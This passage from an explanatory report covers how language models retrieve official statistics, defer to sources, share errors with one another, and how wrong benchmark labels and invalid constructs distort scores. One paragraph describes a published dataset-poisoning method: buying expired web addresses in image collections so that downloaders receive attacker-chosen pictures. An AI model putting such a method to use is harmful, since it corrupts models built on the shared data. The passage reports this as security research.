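2. Software picks out the quantity and the place in the question, matches them to Data Commons codes and fits them into a fixed query template.
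3. The user sees the figure from Data Commons beside the model's own.

In retrieval-augmented generation, the lookup comes before the answer:

1. A version of Gemma turns the user's question into several narrower ones, such as "What is the life expectancy in each country?"
2. The same software fetches a table for each of them.
3. A larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, receives the original question with all the tables and writes the answer.

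The researchers wrote 101 test queries, five of which had nothing to do with statistics.

| Result reported by Radhakrishnan and colleagues | Smaller Gemma | Larger Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| **Lookup while writing** | | |
| Data Commons figure correct | 58% of 366 | 59% of 114 |
| Model's own figure correct | 5% of 366 | 17% of 114 |
| Both wrong | 33% of 366 | 27% of 114 |
| **Lookup before writing** | | |
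| Figures in the answer accurate | 99% of 210 | 99% of 190 |
| Conclusions drawn from the figures correct | 72% of 82 | 76% of 123 |
| Queries answered with statistics | 24% of 101 | 29% of 101 |

The graders compared each figure with the table that the software had retrieved, so the 99% shows only that Gemini copied accurately, not that the table was the right one or that its numbers were correct. About three-quarters of the queries got no statistics from Data Commons, most often because it lacked the data or because Gemma had generated a request for the wrong data. Without the database, though, Gemini gave statistics for only 9% of the queries, and 39% of those figures were accurate.

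Coverage was also low when the model looked up figures as it wrote. Radhakrishnan and colleagues put the share of lookups that returned an answer at 23–24%, although their own counts imply 46% for the smaller model and 28% for the larger. They acknowledge that the team writing the paper did most of the grading, which could have affected the results. (Their section on interleaved retrieval, however, describes its graders as people outside the team.)

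These models are now several generations old, and the method has changed since. In September 2025, Google opened Data Commons to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside data (Shah, 2025, *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*). In February 2026, Google began hosting the service itself (Moscoe, 2026, *Access public data insights faster*).

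### Finding the right figure

Access to a database helped models in recent tests, but most of these tests give little idea of how much. In *StatGPT* (Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) report that ordinary chatbots often give "dangerously 'reasonable' but incorrect figures". In one test, described by the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026), they entered the same request for the growth rates of seven large economies ten times. In *Trusting your LLM*, the research firm Mathematica tested models on 35 questions about American census data. Models that could run code on the data were substantially more accurate than models that could only reason, especially on questions that asked for a description rather than a cause.

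Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues (2026), in *USDC Fellows publish report on using AI to access federal open data*, announced that direct connections to US government databases had improved accuracy by 95%. They did not give the starting accuracy, so a model could have gone from 10% to 19.5%, or from 50% to 97.5%.

The IMF's solution, also called StatGPT, uses a language model to write a query and retrieves the number from the statistical agency's own database. Tebrake and colleagues say this returns the exact published figure "every time". That removes invented numbers, but the model can still write a query for the wrong published figure.

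*A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (Lageweg, Goes and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with current models. The benchmark uses more than 2,000 tables from Statistics Netherlands, whose columns and categories are mostly codes. The models, including GPT 6 and Claude 5, had to turn each question into a database query. Four experts checked every question and its reference query.

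No model scored above 12% on the strictest measure, which required the output to match the reference output exactly. This badly understates how well they did. For a question about electricity deliveries in the town of Amstelveen, GPT 6 returned the right number but got no credit because the reference output also had columns for the region and the sector. Even under a more lenient matching rule, 17% to 53% of the questions in each run had answers that were marked wrong despite having exactly the right data and values.

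A more informative measure gives partial credit for selecting the right quantities and categories, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT 6 did best on the English questions, scoring 0.87 when the researchers supplied the correct tables and 0.62 when a small search model had to find them. On the numbers themselves, it scored 0.74 and 0.52, respectively. The search model put all the necessary tables among its top five for only 65% of English questions, which means much of the loss came before GPT 6 wrote anything. An agent that could search again after a poor result might do better.

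The remaining errors were mostly about meaning. The most common mistake was to filter on the wrong category. A single catalogue leaves plenty of room for this, because having every statistic in one authoritative place does not settle which one a person is asking for. Lageweg and colleagues point out that "green energy" includes biomass in one table and excludes it in another, and that a municipality can merge with its neighbour from one year to the next.

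### When the source contradicts the model

After a successful lookup, the model still has to determine whether to rely on the result. Developers want it to prefer a current database to an outdated memory, but a model that accepts everything it retrieves will also accept the source's errors.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) asked models 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film, each preceded by one sentence that asserted a false answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 98.4%. The rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0% when the models first gave their own answer and then read the same sentence, presented as coming from a new source. The models gave up answers about obscure subjects more readily than answers about famous ones.

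Instructions mattered even more. All five models followed the false sentence nearly every time when the prompt told them to rely only on the document. When it told them to use their own knowledge, the rate fell to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model. A developer can therefore adjust how far a model defers to a source, but the instruction applies to correct and incorrect entries alike.

Facts that change over time may be an exception. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models' answers about these facts are the hardest to change, though these are the facts for which a current source is most useful. Jeripity Venkata measured change by the number of edits to a fact's online database entry and found no such pattern, but most of the questions were about things that don't change, such as a book's author.

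Retrieved sources can also contradict one another. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models (models whose internal settings anyone can download) pairs of tables that disagreed about invented people, places and products. Each table carried the name of an invented source. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Most rarely chose the option to say that the question had no clear answer, even though nothing in the tables except the source names could settle it.

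This ranking is sensible, but repetition easily overturned it. When the same social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models came to prefer it to the government's. Naming two users above a single copy of the table did not have this effect, so the models were responding to the repeated text and not to a second source. The same weakness lets copied registers outvote an accurate one when software merges records. With extra training, Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect by up to 79% in one small model. Their models were fairly small and had to answer without reasoning first, so the largest current systems may be less susceptible.

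### When many systems read the same source

Asking a second AI system guards against a wrong answer only if the two systems make independent mistakes, as the two clerks in double entry do. Systems that depend on the same source may share the same errors, just as every state that used SAVE received the same outdated citizenship codes.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how much protection a second model gives. Suppose two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The share of false claims that both accept is

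p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

If two models accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are uncorrelated, 0.5% of false claims will get past both. A correlation of 0.3 raises this fivefold, to about 2.5%. In the worst case, 5% get past both, because the less accurate model makes every mistake the better one makes and so catches none of them.

Real models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models made the same errors more often, even when they came from different companies.

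*The Oracle's Fingerprint* found a similar pattern in forecasting.

A 2026 paper reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because everyone gets surprising events wrong, but that applies to people too.

Choosing models from different families gives limited protection against shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models by reading their judgements from their internal activity. With one method of reading them, pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing a more accurate second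 model can be better than choosing one that differs more from the first.

Voting has the same limits. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on a test of Colombian law, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting gave no way to identify which one.

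None of these studies shows that shared training data cause the correlation. Some wrong answers may be tempting to any model. In the Dutch statistics test, all four models chose wrong categories on the same 45 of 307 English questions, and Lageweg and colleagues attribute this to the questions and tables, not to any particular model. Errors in the answer key could also explain part of the higher correlation among accurate models, because those models would all be marked wrong for giving the right answer. But for someone who relies on a second opinion, shared mistakes do the same harm whatever their cause.

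A shared source also gives an attacker a single target. Large collections of training images often consist of a list of web addresses, from which each developer downloads the pictures. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues pointed out that some of these addresses had expired and were for sale. They calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two widely used collections for $60. Everyone who downloaded that collection afterwards would have received the pictures the attacker had put at those addresses.

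In 2009 the University of Alabama at Birmingham concluded that a former researcher had probably faked about a dozen structures in the Protein Data Bank. One of them, of an immune system protein, had appeared in the journal *Nature* in 2006. The researcher had deposited the supposed measurements along with the structure, so other crystallographers could check them. Within months they became suspicious because the measurements lacked the signal that water in a real crystal produces.

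## How the right answers are set, and what errors in them do to a score

Unlike the faked protein structures, most wrong reference answers come from honest mistakes, or from choices that suited one purpose but not another. A benchmark score counts how often a model matches the reference answers, so when one is wrong, a good model can lose a point or a worse model can gain a point it has not earned.

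### Where labels come from

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, describe four sources of labels: instruments, experts, crowds and synthetic data. Coding benchmarks use a fifth, software tests.

Even instruments, which seem the most objective source of right answers, depend on somebody choosing which one to use, where to point it and what counts as an example. Researchers who catalogued fresh impact craters on Mars called a crater fresh if an earlier picture showed the spot without it and a later one showed it there. A new crater in a place with no earlier picture would not have qualified.

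The choice of categories can change the results a great deal. Högberg and colleagues describe a team that trained a model to sort the Martian surface into 14 types of terrain, with 74% accuracy. The team then grouped the same pixels into 5 broader classes, trained a new model and got 92%. Some of that rise comes simply from merging classes. If two kinds of sand become one class, confusing them no longer counts as a mistake, even if the model is no better at classifying terrain. Which set of labels is right depends on the use. Someone choosing a landing site for a rover has to decide which distinctions matter for a safe landing and what error rate is acceptable.

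Experts label the cases that take specialist knowledge to judge, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. Whoever recruits them chooses which experts to ask and what to do when the experts don't know the answer. One popular dataset uses a field guide to sort mushrooms into edible and poisonous. Its creator grouped mushrooms of unknown edibility with the poisonous ones, which is sensible when the labels are used to decide what to eat. But the dataset doesn't mark which mushrooms were unknown, so a model trained on it may learn to classify a harmless mushroom as poisonous.

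Crowds are a cheaper source of labels. About 49,000 paid workers in 167 countries helped label ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by checking whether a picture showed a given thing. The creators kept the pictures on which enough workers agreed. When five workers are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. Voting helps much less if the instructions mislead all five in the same way.

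The creators of synthetic data know the right answers because they put them there. For example, researchers have inserted artificial cancer nodules into real lung scans to see whether software and people could find them. The nodules' locations are certain, but a high score is informative only if the artificial nodules look enough like real ones.

A benchmark that uses software tests runs the program a model has written and checks what it does, rather than comparing it with a stored answer. This allows for many different correct solutions, but whoever writes the test still has to decide which behaviour to check and how exactly it must match.

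Högberg and colleagues conclude that every ground truth is a human construction. They argue that other choices would have produced other labels, so a dataset is not simply the best record of natural facts. They also reject treating an expert as an oracle or a neutral sensor, because doctors disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier readings. More data may help a model work in more settings, but somebody has to choose that data too. They accept that documenting all these choices takes effort, but think it is worthwhile.

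Their argument is most convincing for categories and thresholds, and less so for questions with a definite answer. A mark scheme that gives 42 when the sum comes to 41 contains a mistake rather than an alternative construction of the truth, and the mistake's effect on scores can be calculated.

### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose every question in a test has two options, a share e of the labels are wrong, and a model gives the truly correct answer to a share a of the questions. The model gets a point when it is right and the label is right, or when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong option for them to agree on. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the errors in the labels, its score is

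s = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a.

With 10% of the labels wrong, a perfect model scores 90%. A model that is right 95% of the time scores 86%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 82%. The gap between them has shrunk from five points to four. Subtracting one model's score from another's shows that every gap shrinks by the same factor:

s₁ − s₂ = (1 − 2e)(a₁ − a₂).

A smaller gap is harder to tell from luck. The number of questions needed to detect a gap grows roughly with 1 divided by the square of the gap. With e = 0.1, the gap shrinks to 0.8 of its size, so a tester needs about 1/0.8² ≈ 1.56 times as many questions.

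Wrong labels do less damage when a question has more options, because a mistaken model is less likely to pick the same wrong answer as the label. With k options, and mistakes spread evenly among the wrong ones, the factor is 1 − ek/(k − 1). For four options and e = 0.1, it is 0.87. For free-form answers with the same e, it is close to 1 − e, or 0.9.

As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong and the mistakes are unrelated, the better model still scores higher on average. The ranking can flip when the label errors match one model's own mistakes. Let q be the share of questions on which the model and the label are both wrong. On a two-choice test the score is then exactly

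s = a − e + 2q.

Here are two models on a test of 1,000 questions, of which 100 have wrong labels.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 950 | 900 |
| Mistakes that match a wrong label | 5 | 80 |
| Mistakes on questions with correct labels | 45 | 20 |
| Score | 86% | 96% |

Model A is more accurate, but model B scores ten points higher. B would overtake A if only 31 of its mistakes matched errors in the answer key. This could happen if B learned from the same faulty textbook as the labellers, if a model related to B produced the labels, or if B had memorised the answer key.

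### Early audits

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) reported the first broad measurement of label errors, covering ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. The team used software to flag labels that disagreed with a trained model's predictions, then had five crowd workers review each flagged example it checked. On average, the workers confirmed about half of the flags. The team estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across the ten datasets, and about 6% in ImageNet's validation set.

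Experts then checked a sample of the ImageNet pictures that the software had not flagged and found problems with 16% of them, which suggests that nearly 20% of the set has some fault. But more than half of the problem pictures in this sample showed objects from two ImageNet categories, so their labels were incomplete rather than false.

Correcting the errors left the overall ranking of 34 image models largely unchanged, but nearly reversed their ranking on the pictures whose labels reviewers had changed. On those pictures, NASNet, a large model, fell from first to 29th, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models may have learned the labellers' habitual mistakes. The corrected labels may also favour models similar to ResNet-50, such as ResNet-18, because the team used ResNet-50's predictions to choose which ImageNet pictures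 to review.

Language benchmarks had similar problems. MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, was for several years a standard way to compare language models. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts rechecked 100 questions from each subject. They estimated that 6.49% of all the test's questions were faulty, but in virology the figure was 57%. Some faults were copying errors, such as recording the answer as C when the source gave B. Other questions lacked material needed to answer them, such as "equation 16" from a textbook.

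Removing the faulty virology questions moved the largest version of Llama 3.1 from eighth to joint first among ten leading models. The jump is less dramatic than it sounds, because only 43 questions remained and the four models in first place were just one question ahead of the next three.

### Humanity's Last Exam

By 2025 the best models scored above 90% on MMLU, and researchers wanted harder questions. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, describe how they built Humanity's Last Exam. Nearly 1,000 experts supplied its 2,500 questions, competing for $500,000 in prizes. The organisers accepted a question for review only if leading models failed it, though they allowed one model to get a multiple-choice question right, in case it had guessed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then checked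 these questions, but the organisers did not expect them to verify every solution in full.

This filter makes a test harder, but it also raises the share of wrong labels, because a model that correctly answers a mislabelled question appears to fail it. Suppose 1,000 people each submit a question, and 50 of the recorded answers are wrong. If models match the recorded answer on 80% of the sound questions and 2% of the faulty ones, the filter keeps 190 sound questions and 49 faulty ones, raising the faulty share from 5% to about 20%. With stronger models that solve 95% of the sound questions, about half of the remaining questions would be faulty. Careful review is therefore more important for a hard benchmark than for an easy one.

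In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, checked 321 chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam with its own literature-search system and outside experts. According to the summary in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), about 30% of the official answers conflicted with published research, about 50% had support, and the rest depended on interpretation. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

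The organisers' own review of biology, chemistry and health questions found a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. The organisers argued that a single reviewer can miss a decades-old paper that settles the matter, and that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which a literature search cannot confirm. The first argument is a good reason to use several reviewers. The second is weaker, because accepting an answer that outsiders cannot check means trusting a contributor who had a financial reason to submit questions that models would get wrong.

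The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public exam as a whole, based on a sample of 200 questions. If every disputed label were wrong, a model that knew all the right answers would score only about 85%.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, is a more thorough revision. The team approved 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and marked 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation, which does not affect a score. Models' scores rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on the text-only questions where the team had changed the problem or the answer, and by 8 to 12 points on the whole text-only exam. The ratio of these rises implies that the team changed the problem or the answer in roughly a quarter of the text-only questions.

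As with ImageNet, the corrections hardly changed the overall ranking but did change the ranking on the corrected questions, where GPT-5.2 rose from third to first as its score went from 14% to 52%. The gap between the best and worst models on the whole exam narrowed slightly, from 20.5 points to 19.2, whereas the simple formula predicts that it would widen. The formula assumes that wrong labels fall at random, but here they fell on questions that all the models did fairly well on once the questions were corrected.

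There is reason to be cautious about the size of these gains. Two of the eight models that Zhai and colleagues tested were Qwen models, which Alibaba makes. The team also used models' answers as part of its evidence that a question was faulty. Experts made the final decisions, but the process may have been better at finding errors that lowered models' scores than errors that raised them.

By October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, had replaced the original exam in its index of model capabilities with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. The company also revised ambiguous and incorrect questions in its own knowledge test.

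### Coding tasks and faulty tests

Software tests can be wrong in two directions. They can fail a correct program or pass an incorrect one. If they fail a share α of correct programs and pass a share β of incorrect ones, a model whose programs are correct with probability a scores

s = a(1 − α) + (1 − a)β,

and gaps between models shrink by the factor 1 − α − β. (The two-choice formula is the case where α and β both equal e.) The two kinds of error can partly cancel in a single score. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.3, a model that is right 80% of the time scores 78%, which looks almost perfect as a measurement. But a model that is right 70% of the time scores 72%, so a ten-point gap has become six.

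SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real projects, was a standard coding benchmark for some time. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, though the audit did not cover the other 362. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, and it recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro.

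It withdrew that recommendation in 2026, after auditing the new benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final judgement, which put the number of broken tasks at 200 (27.4%). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Nobody gave the other 445 tasks the same detailed review, so the true figure could be higher.

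The auditors found four main faults:

- **Overly strict tests** check details that the instructions never mentioned, and so fail programs that work.
- **Underspecified instructions** leave out something that the hidden tests require.
- **Low-coverage tests** miss part of the requested feature. One task asks for users to be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but its tests always supply an email address.
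- **Misleading instructions** contradict the tests. In a task that The Decoder described, the instructions called for one space and the hidden test expected two.

Most of these faults arise because programmers wrote the tests to check one particular change to a project, often after a long discussion with colleagues, not to judge every possible solution.

The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, in eight months. If the 30% of tasks that auditors called broken had been impossible, no model could have passed more than 70%, so the leading model must have passed many of them.

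| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| All other tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Fewest broken tasks the leading model can have passed | 56 | 105 |
| Tasks whose main fault was low-coverage tests | About 30 | About 69 |

OpenAI found that low-coverage tests accept incomplete programs, which explains some of these passes. But too few tasks have such tests to explain all of the passes, even if the model passed every one of those tasks. The other explanations are inferred. A model may guess an unstated requirement from the conventions in the surrounding code. It may also have seen the project's real solution in its training data, because the public tasks come from public code, and recalling that solution earns the same credit as solving the problem. Some tests may also reject many correct programs but not all of them. The pass rate alone cannot show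 how much each of these contributed.

OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models. These tasks would not rely on tests left over from old projects, but the developers would still have to decide what counts as a solution.

### When competent people disagree

Some disputes remain after everyone has checked their work. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

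κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is how often two people agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% of cases and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.6. When Gema and colleagues had several people check the same MMLU questions for errors, kappa was 1.0 in formal logic, 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality. So even the number of faulty questions in a benchmark depends on who looks for them.

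The type of fault also varies by subject. Among the questions in Humanity's Last Exam that failed the first check, reviewers judged 37% of the mathematics answers to be plainly wrong, while in engineering and the humanities they mostly could not decide whether the answers were right.

When annotators disagree, the usual solution is to record the majority's answer as the label. An alternative is to keep the whole distribution of answers. Suppose six of ten radiologists call a growth on a scan benign, and four call it malignant. One model gives a 100% chance that the growth is benign, and another gives 60%. A standard score for a probability is the square of its distance from the outcome, so lower is better.

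| Score (lower is better) | Says 100% benign | Says 60% benign |
|---|---|---|
| Against the majority label | 0 | 0.16 |
| Averaged over all ten radiologists | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The overconfident model scores higher than the cautious one against the majority label, but the ranking reverses when they are scored against the distribution of opinions. The four dissenting opinions are probably the most useful part of the record for a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy.

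Whether to take a vote or keep every labeller's answer depends on why the labellers disagree. If a later biopsy shows what a growth was, that result should replace the vote. If some labellers were careless, keeping their answers preserves their mistakes. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that weights labellers by their estimated reliability, much as truth-discovery algorithms weight conflicting registers. It too assumes each case has one true answer.

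That assumption is doubtful for a question such as whether a joke is offensive. Högberg and colleagues favour keeping the variation in such cases, because a majority vote presents one group's view as everyone's. But a distribution also describes only the people who answered. OpenAI researchers who trained an early GPT-3 model on human preferences warned that their 40 contractors did not represent everyone who would use it. Estimating a distribution accurately also requires many people. If 60% of a population would choose an answer, a sample of five people estimates that share with a typical error of 22 percentage points. Reducing the error to five points takes about 100 people per question.

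### Accurate labels for the wrong thing

A label can be accurate and undisputed but still record the wrong thing. The best-known case concerns software that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care, such as more appointments and more of a nurse's time. By industry estimates, they applied software of this kind to about 200 million people a year. The extra care was meant for the patients who needed it most, but databases don't record need directly, so the developers trained the software to predict each patient's medical costs, which insurers record for everyone.

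In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study in *Science* of how one such product worked at a large hospital. The product predicted patients' costs from insurance data such as age, diagnoses and past costs, but not race. Patients whose predicted costs were in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically, and others above the 55th percentile were referred to their doctors for consideration. The researchers compared the predictions with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

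The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but at the same score Black patients were sicker. At the threshold for automatic entry, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. This was because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of conditions, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. The software correctly predicted that they would cost less, and the hospital treated lower cost as lower need. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that if equally sick patients had been equally likely to qualify, the Black share of those admitted automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

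An audit like those of ImageNet or MMLU would have found no errors, because the bills were correct. The researchers found the problem only when they compared the scores with a different measure of need.

To test a fix, the researchers trained three models on the same inputs and changed only the label. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21% when it was avoidable cost, such as emergency visits, and 27% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The software's developer confirmed the original problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

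Cost was a reasonable choice, because sick people do cost more on average and one purpose of these programmes is to save money by preventing emergencies. The replacement is also flawed, because diagnoses require seeing a doctor, and people with poor access to care will have conditions that nobody has recorded. The researchers partly addressed this by checking blood pressure, blood sugar and other test results, which showed the same pattern, although patients who rarely see a doctor also have fewer test results.

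In October 2019 New York's insurance and health regulators asked UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software, to stop using it unless the company could show that the software did not discriminate. Optum replied that predicted cost was only one of many pieces of information the product gave doctors. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule that requires many healthcare providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools whose inputs measure characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The rule starts from a tool's inputs, but the fault in Optum's software was in its label.

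## Whether a benchmark measures the ability it names

Like the bills behind Optum's software, a benchmark's answer key can be accurate without measuring what people want to know. Even when a model gets its score without cheating, the score can be a poor guide to the "reasoning" or "fairness" in the benchmark's title.

### Where the idea of construct validity came from

Psychologists met this problem first, in tests of qualities such as intelligence and anxiety. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what researchers should investigate about a test before publishing it. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains that the committee had to distinguish four types of validity. Predictive and concurrent validity are both forms of criterion validity, which concerns how well test scores match an outside result.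 That result is measured later for predictive validity and at the same time as the test for concurrent validity. Content validity concerns how well the questions cover the subject. Cronbach and Meehl call the fourth type, construct validity, the committee's "chief innovation". It matters most when no outside criterion can settle what a test measures.

Researchers can't check a reasoning test by observing reasoning ability directly, the way a typing school can check a typing test by watching people type. They have to work out what else should be true if the test measures reasoning, and then find out whether it is.

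In 1959 Donald Campbell, who later wrote about the corruption of social indicators, and Donald Fiske turned two predictions into a standard check. Scores on two tests of the same construct should correlate strongly even when the tests use different methods (convergent validity), and each test's scores should correlate less strongly with scores on tests of other constructs (discriminant validity). If scores on a mathematics exam correlate as strongly with scores on a geography exam as with those on another mathematics exam, the first exam may be measuring general schooling or skill at sitting exams.

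The psychologist Samuel Messick later treated construct validity as the overarching idea, with the other kinds of validity contributing evidence for it. He also held that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score rather than to the test itself. For example, a pupil's marks on a maths test can be good evidence that she can add fractions but poor evidence that she reasons well.

### From an ability to a claim

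*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) treats a benchmark as a series of decisions. Its creators pick an ability, define it, choose tasks that call for it and a rule for scoring the answers, and make a claim about the ability from the scores. The paper traces these steps for GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems from 2021. This invented problem resembles a typical one: Eggs come in boxes of 12. Nia buys three boxes and breaks five eggs. How many are left?

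GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The GSM8K paper defines its subject fairly clearly, as grade-school problems that need only basic arithmetic, but it attributes their difficulty to a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Two models with the same score may therefore have failed for different reasons, one because it misread the questions and the other because it reasoned badly. Bean and colleagues suggest recording how much of each skill every problem requires.

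GSM8K also tests arithmetic. A model can work out that it must multiply 12 by 3 and subtract 5, and then get the multiplication wrong. The model in the original GSM8K paper had a calculator for this reason, but the calculator is not part of the benchmark, so other models may have been tested without one. The benchmark also lacks reworded versions of its problems, although small changes in wording can make a model answer incorrectly. Models did markedly worse on a new set of similar problems, probably because some of the original problems were in their training data.

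The scoring rule gives a mark only if the final number matches the answer key exactly, so a model can get the mark through faulty reasoning or lose it through one slip in otherwise sound reasoning. Strict matching can also fail when the instructions conflict with the answer key. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on bAbI and instructed them to reply in a single word. But 52 of the 1,000 questions ask for a two-step route such as "west north", so a model that obeyed the instruction could not get the mark. On all 52 of those questions, 47 of the models scored zero.

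The last thing to check is the claim people make from the score. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics. They are less satisfied when people treat the score as a measure of "logical reasoning", because nobody has shown how performance on grade-school mathematics relates to logical reasoning.

Benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software, can fail in more ways. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study that found flawed tasks in seven of the ten agent benchmarks it examined. In one set of airline-booking tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38%, because leaving the bookings unchanged counted as success on many of them.

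### What 445 benchmark papers report

GSM8K is better documented than most benchmarks. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks, all from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| What the reviewers looked for | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Any evidence that the benchmark is a valid measure of it | 53.4% |
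| A comparison with other benchmarks of something similar | 35.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The reviewers considered 47.8% of the definitions contested, such as that of "harmlessness", which people understand in many ways. That leaves about 41% of the benchmarks with a definition most researchers would accept. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Many used whatever questions were easily available, which can narrow a test without anyone noticing. For example, if a benchmark reuses an exam that forbids calculators, the examiners will have picked numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score is weak evidence that a model can handle harder numbers.

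The problem in the last row of the table is the easiest to fix. Suppose a model answers 80% of 500 questions correctly. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 percentage points, so the margin of error is about 3.5 points either way. Another model may score two points higher only because the choice of questions happened to favor it, and a reader who sees only the two scores wouldn't know that.

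These figures probably make the field look better than it is in one respect, since "any evidence" could be as little as an argument that the tasks look realistic. They also leave out benchmarks that companies publish outside conferences, including some of the best known. Classifying papers this way takes judgement, and two reviewers who read the same 46 papers had only moderate agreement beyond chance (0.52, where 1 is perfect). A paper that offers no evidence of validity may still describe a valid test, but somebody has to look at the scores to find out.

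### Checking a test against other tests

Campbell and Fiske's check needs at least two constructs and two methods. Suppose five models take two tests of reasoning and two of bias. For each construct, one test is multiple choice and the other uses written answers that another AI model grades. The table ranks the models on each test, with 1 as the best.

| Model | Reasoning, multiple choice | Reasoning, written | Bias, multiple choice | Bias, written |
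|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two rankings agree, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. With d for the difference between a model's two ranks and n for the number of models, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/[n(n² − 1)].

For the two reasoning tests, the differences are −1, −2, 2, −1 and 2. Their squares add up to 14, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 14)/(5 × 24) = 0.3. The same sum for every pair gives this table:

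| | Reasoning, written | Bias, multiple choice | Bias, written |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning, multiple choice** | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
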